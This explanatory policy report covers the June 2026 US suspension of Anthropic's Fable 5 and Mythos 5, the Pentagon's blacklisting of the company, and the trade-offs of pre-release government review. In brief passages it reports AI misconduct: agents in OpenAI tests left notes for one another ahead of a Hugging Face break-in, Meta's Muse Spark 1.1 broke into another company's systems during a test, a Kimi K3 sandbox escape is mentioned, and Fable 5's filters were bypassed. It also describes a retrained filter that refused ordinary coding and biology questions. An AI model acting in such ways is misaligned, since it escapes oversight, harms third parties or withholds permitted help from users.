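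### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to use for defending computer systems.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A few trusted partners |
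| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for access by any foreign national | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | The department exempted a list of American institutions | No customers | More than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls | No customers | The same institutions |
| 1 July | Anthropic reopened Fable 5 | The public | The same institutions, with talks on adding others |

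The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said it could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 stopped responding at 9:59 pm, less than five hours later, according to a log by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

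Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, may have wanted the ban to make the model unavailable to everyone. According to a reporter's post collected by Backlist, Dario Amodei told him that the ban meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out at all, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The quotation is second-hand and therefore weak evidence, but if it is accurate, the department used a rule about foreigners to take a product away from Americans.

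### What worried the government

News reports seem to disagree on whether Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave a basis for the restrictions. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, says Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says he gave no basis. He most likely named the kind of risk the regulation requires but not the facts behind it. That would fit Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in which the company complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

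It later came out that researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and also sells its own models, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. On this account, the bypass only let people do routine security work that the filters had blocked as a precaution. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its models back.

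Officials also worried about who already had Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says they thought some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Anthropic's tests do not address this concern. It might also explain why the department let Mythos 5 back before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, since limiting access to a list of American institutions would exclude foreign partners but would not fix a hole in Fable 5's filters.

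Accounts also differ on what the government told Anthropic before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. But the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* cites an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to stop the launch. Both could be true if one office approved the model while another objected, in which case Anthropic had no way of knowing whose approval counted.

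### The price of getting the models back

Anthropic trained a new filter to catch the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that the returned model was more restrictive with coding and refused basic biology questions.

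CAISSI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If they did say that about the old set, the government's own testers gave little support for a worldwide ban. But the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that month, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what the testers thought.

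Beyond the filter, the company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, Anthropic engineers to work beside the testers, and computing power for government research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick noted the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" and reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

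On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government. OpenAI had received a request, not an order, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products for two weeks. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme. The suspension could make companies more cooperative, or more careful about what they let testers see.

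### How an export rule reached customers in America

American export law covers technical knowledge as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A chip designer in Texas may therefore need a licence before showing certain plans to a Chinese colleague in the same office.

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get its product. The letter takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude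 Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The legal basis for Lutnick's order is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that customers never receive the model, because they only send requests to Anthropic's servers. The department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power. The rule on military intelligence also applies only to particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered Canadians as well as Russians. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual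 basis for fearing foreign intelligence services.

Officials do not have to warn the company, show it their evidence or hear its side before sending such a letter. The 2018 Act does set out a process of consultation and public notice for deciding which technologies count as emerging. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. They also asked which tests he had relied on, whether officials had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

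Afterwards, the company can apply for a licence, but officials normally have up to 90 days to decide, five times as long as the controls lasted. It can also appeal to the under secretary who runs export controls, but he works for Lutnick. Courts offer limited help because the Act exempts these decisions from the general law that lets judges overturn arbitrary agency actions. A judge could still consider whether Lutnick had the power to send the letter, but would have little scope to review whether he used that power sensibly.

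Legion LegalTech, a start-up with staff in Canada whose software drafts legal documents, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the Act. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* says Legion dropped the case once Fable 5 was back, so no judge ruled on the argument. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* reports that Anthropic was still negotiating when Legion sued, and told Bloomberg that it was "grateful to the administration". A right of appeal may be of little use to a company that needs the goodwill of the officials whose decision it would be appealing.

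### Fast action without a standard

The government can defend what it did. Three days after a model with exceptional hacking skills was released to the public, it had a report that people could get around the model's filters. It also suspected that a partner had links to China. It acted within days and withdrew the order 18 days later, after what Lutnick described as an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, a month of hearings would have left the model available to attackers in the meantime. Congress had also given the department no better-suited power.

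However, the department had no public standard that Anthropic could have checked its model against on 9 June. Defenders lost access to the models along with everyone else, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end.

It is well documented that the government acted quickly, but not that the bypass was dangerous. The public evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, suggests that the bypass gave users little they could not get from other models. That evidence does not prove favouritism either. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same flaws. Officials may have singled out Anthropic, or they may only have reacted to the one report they had received.

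In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has since called for the same rules to apply to every frontier developer.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic had some reason to suspect that the government held a grudge against it. In February 2026 it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The department used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the label in two courts.

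In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations in August. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The department also kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after the designation, which would be strange if it feared sabotage.

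On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the question under that statute is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work. The dissenting judge replied that the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

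Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received notice on 4 March but did not get the written determination until 19 March. In its later petition, the company said the majority had excused gaps in the procedure because a proper one would not have changed the decision (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Foretek (2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November not to rehear the case (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

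The blacklist shows how little protection a vague statute gives, although it did not stop the public from using a model and governments have wide freedom to choose their suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the September ruling could allow action against any American supplier whose restrictions interfere with the government's work. In just over three months, the government penalised Anthropic first for restricting a model too tightly and then for restricting one too loosely. The two complaints are compatible, since the military and the public use models for different things, but Anthropic could not have looked up in advance what either department would accept.

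Italy handled a dispute with a developer more openly. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority published its reasons with the order and, about two weeks later, a list of conditions. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had given users more information about their data and added an age check. Publishing its reasons did not delay the authority, but its task was easier than Lutnick's because a privacy complaint involves no military secrets.

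### Limits on the power, and what they cost

A published threshold would make it harder to treat similar models differently. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department use a temporary category of its export rules to list the technical features that worry it. If the threshold in June had been the ability to find the flaws described in Amazon's report, it would also have covered GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, according to Anthropic's tests. Officials would have had to restrict other American models too, or explain what made Fable 5 different. But a threshold takes time to write and may miss a new kind of danger, and the test questions would still have to stay secret.

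Anthropic has begun drafting such criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. These are sensible criteria, but the companies would be setting the standard for their own products.

Putting the reasons for an urgent order in writing would probably delay it by only a few hours. Attackers could learn the bypass if the reasons were published in full, so officials might have to give the technical part only to the developer. They may also have to withhold how they learned that a foreign service had access. But they had no good reason to hide the bypass from Anthropic, which needed the details to fix it.

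A deadline would stop an emergency order from dragging on. Lutnick's order was to last "until further notice". Congress could borrow from the law on foreign intelligence wiretaps, which lets the attorney general start a wiretap in an emergency but requires an application to a secret court within seven days. Under a similar rule, Lutnick could still have suspended the models on 12 June but would have had to give a judge his evidence by 19 June. The wiretap court usually hears only the government, but this judge should also hear the developer. Officials who are still investigating after a week could lose a case about a real danger, much as the release-by-default rule in the American AI Security Act could let a dangerous model through.

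In June a member of Trump's cabinet made the decision, advised by testers from his own department who later reportedly gained an informal channel to the White House. An independent commission would be harder for a president to pressure. But it would take longer to decide and give more people access to secrets, and the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect commissioners from dismissal. A federal judge is better protected but would depend on the testers' technical advice, so officials must not be able to edit that advice. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a judge, though Amazon's report would probably not have met the bill's threshold for harm.

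Judicial review after the event is slow. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic won its first court order on 26 March, 22 days after it received notice. That was unusually quick, but still longer than the whole June suspension. The appeal court's ruling suggests that review is also weak unless the statute specifies what judges must check. Congress could state that an order is void if officials skip the notice or act to punish a company's speech. Judges already examine classified evidence in private, which makes secrecy less of an obstacle.

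Reports to Congress would barely slow decisions, because officials could write them after acting and put the sensitive parts in a classified version. The four representatives offered Lutnick a classified meeting to cover such material. Reports would be most useful if they also covered informal pressure. When officials ask a company to delay a launch, as they did with GPT-5.6, there is no order for a judge to review and no deadline to enforce. A yearly list of the requests made to each company would let legislators see whether officials asked as much of the president's friends as of his critics.

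## What inspection would delay and what it would miss

Even officials who used their powers fairly would need time to test a model, and customers, hospitals and security teams would have to wait for it. The reviews proposed so far would last 30 or 60 days, which is short for a government but long given how quickly frontier models improve.

### A month in index points

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the highest score has risen 14 points a year. At that rate, a 30-day review delays about 1.2 points of progress, and a 60-day review about 2.3.

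The index's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, which charts it. Those models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, so a 30-day review delays the equivalent of about 6 per cent of the progress between them. That is less than the uncertainty in a single score, since Epoch's 90 per cent range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

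The delay also shouldn't build up from one model to the next. If every model spends 30 days in review, each reaches the public a month late, but its developer can train the next one in the meantime. However, Axios' sources said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during a review under the White House's framework, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, and those staff need the newest model to build its successor, each review could also delay the next model.

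The index is a poor measure of lost sales. Thirteen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every 53 days, so a developer that waited 30 days while its competitors did not could lose more than half its time in the lead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the top score for 23 days in late 2025, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro would never have led if Google had waited 30 days and OpenAI had not, but it would still have led for 23 days if both had waited.

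The index doesn't measure danger either. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was about 5 points behind the top model on it, or a little over four months of progress. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was much further behind at hacking. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did. A delay of 1.2 points could therefore hold back nothing dangerous, or the first model able to take over a bank's network.

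### What reviews have delayed so far

A government review delays release by less than its full length if it overlaps with the developer's own testing. Suppose a developer's final safety tests take three weeks. If government testers start on the same day and take 30 days, they delay release by nine days. Overlap is harder to arrange if officials want a version nearly ready for release, as they reportedly do, because the developer may still be changing the model. Testers could start on an earlier version and use the last week to check the final one.

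There is little public evidence of actual delays, partly because companies don't have to disclose that they took part. The clearest case is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to government-approved partners on 26 June 2026 after a request from officials. Epoch dates the release of Sol, the model's main version, to 9 July, which suggests the public waited about 13 days, or half an index point.

Kimi K3 shows that a short review need not delay a release. Moonshot offered the model on its own servers from 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their findings on 23 July. But they had time for only a few tests, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which ones they could run.

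### China and the smaller developers

Trump refused to sign the first draft of Executive Order 14409 because he feared it would make America lose its lead over China. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so how far they trail the best closed models gives a rough idea of that lead. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026.

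At 14 points a year, a four-month lag would be a gap of 4.7 points, but the measured gap was 8 points (90 per cent interval 7 to 11). Much of the difference comes from a generous definition of catching up. An open-weight model was counted as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of many resamples of the test results. When it had to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

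A 30-day review would therefore use up a quarter of the lead by the four-month estimate, or about a seventh if the lead is measured in points. Edwards and Emberson also think they may have understated the lead, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. A government test of one Chinese model supports the point about private tests. Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

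How much a review would shorten the American lead also depends on how Chinese developers keep up. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Moonshot has not responded. If Chinese developers depend on distillation, a review would delay them too, because they can't copy an American model until the public can use it. Otherwise, each review shortens the American lead by its full length. The American government and the developer still have the model during a review, though, so the delay harms American customers and exports more than national defence.

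The framework probably excludes most smaller American developers, so it would not delay them. According to Nolan, they worry instead that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and companies that publish weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Others told her that exclusion helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible, since a hospital choosing software might well want a reviewed model but a start-up building a game would hardly care. Publishing the framework would at least let small developers find out whether they can apply.

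### Models that staff already use

A developer's staff may have used a model for months before the developer submits it for review. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers have traced the Hugging Face attack back to early May, two months before the break-in, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another.

Inspectors could still help by checking the company's controls earlier, which need not delay a launch. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators and Trahan's proposed audits would all cover this stage. The checks would also have to include contractors. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test, after the testing company Irregular misconfigured the test environment.

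### Weights that anyone can alter

A review of an open-weight model can quickly become outdated, because users can train away its refusals and the developer can no longer monitor or ban anyone, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. GLM-5.2's refusals were weak to begin with. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working exploits. Reviewers of an open-weight model should therefore rely little on its refusals, retrain it as an attacker might, and judge it by what it can do after retraining.

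Publishing a model's weights also lets attackers try repeatedly without the developer noticing. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A developer might close the account of someone doing this on its servers after a few attempts, but it could not cut off someone running the weights on their own hardware. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate, however, and each failure on a real network could alert its defenders.

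AISI estimates that a long attempt costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. The low price also helps honest users and researchers who need the weights to study how models work. Users can run open-weight models without sending private data to anyone.

The White House's framework excludes open-weight models, so inspecting them before release would need a new rule. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers, then release the weights once testers have reported. Moonshot planned an 11-day gap between the two steps, which was enough for a preliminary test but not for retraining. AISI recommends combining measures such as changes to training, audits and limits on access. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the American government to consider restricting open releases that rely on unauthorised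 distillation. Such a restriction would also protect their business, and it would not cover dangerous open-weight models trained without unauthorised distillation.

### Developers who never submit

A Chinese company has little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model. But once the company publishes the weights, a government can test the model without permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the test questions. CAISI's report is dated 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release.

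CAISI published this assessment and the one of Kimi K3 in July, although officials had reportedly told it in June to stop publishing. Perhaps the order covered only American models, or officials made an exception. Such reports help defenders. A hospital that learns what a free model can do to a poorly defended network can better judge what to fix first.

Testing after release can't stop anyone from using the model, and it doesn't work well for foreign models whose weights stay private. Testers would have to send their questions to the foreign company's servers and accept whatever version it chose to show them.

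Demis Hassabis's plan would eventually require models to pass tests before entering the American market. That would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to submit their models. The requirement could keep Kimi K3 out of American products, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from running the model on their own computer. Export controls on chips might slow foreign developers down, though if Kratsios is right about Moonshot, some chips have got past them. The remaining protection is to strengthen the systems attackers would target, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

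### The time a review buys

How long defenders have to prepare depends on how soon an open-weight model matches the best closed one. AISI estimates that this takes 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on short tasks and one almost seven months older on simulated networks. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again. Neither covers biology.

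A review doesn't automatically add to this period. Suppose a developer finishes a closed model on 1 September, and an equally capable open-weight model would normally follow 4 to 7 months after the closed model's release. The table shows how long a bank on the government's list of trusted partners could spend preparing with the closed model.

| Arrangement | Bank gets the model | Public gets it | Bank's time, if open-weight developers work independently | Bank's time, if they need the public release |
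|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 September | 1 September | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months |
| One month for officials only | 1 October | 1 October | 3 to 6 months | 4 to 7 months |
| One month for officials, then one for partners | 1 October | 1 November | 3 to 6 months | 5 to 8 months |
| One month for officials and partners together | 1 September | 1 October | 4 to 7 months | 5 to 8 months |

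A review by officials alone can leave the bank with less time, because it waits while open-weight developers keep working. Officials could make up for some of this by reporting the flaws they find to whoever can fix them. The bank does best if it starts work on the same day as the officials, because it then loses no time to open-weight developers and gets a month's head start on criminals who would misuse the public version. But more people would then have a powerful model before anyone had checked it.

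A December 2026 result suggests how much defenders have to do in that time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every run they completed. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, this one had automated defences and no planted route for an attacker. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

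The simulated network was still easier to attack than many real ones. No security staff were monitoring it, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting point than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

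OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. It could also take longer. AISI warns that the lag can't be used to predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the most recent jumps in hacking ability.

### Whether a few months are worth it

Supporters of review consider a month a large part of such a short period. If a browser maker gets a new model a month early, finds 50 serious flaws and sends out an automatic update, it protects hundreds of millions of people before criminals can use the model. Everyone else gets the model a month late, which sets them back 1.2 index points. On those figures, the review looks worth the delay, even if most reviews find nothing.

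Critics can reply that few defenders work as fast as a browser maker. A small hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers will be exposed whether it has four months or five to prepare, so money for new computers would help it more than a month's delay. The review would also delay every model, including those that could help the hospital's staff find weaknesses in its systems, while foreign open-weight models would arrive without review.

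Both sides may be right about different defenders. A month is much more valuable when one company can repair a flaw for everyone who uses its software than when thousands of organisations each have to make their own repairs. For each flaw that partners find during early access, officials could record how long the repair took to reach the people who needed it, which would show how common each case is.
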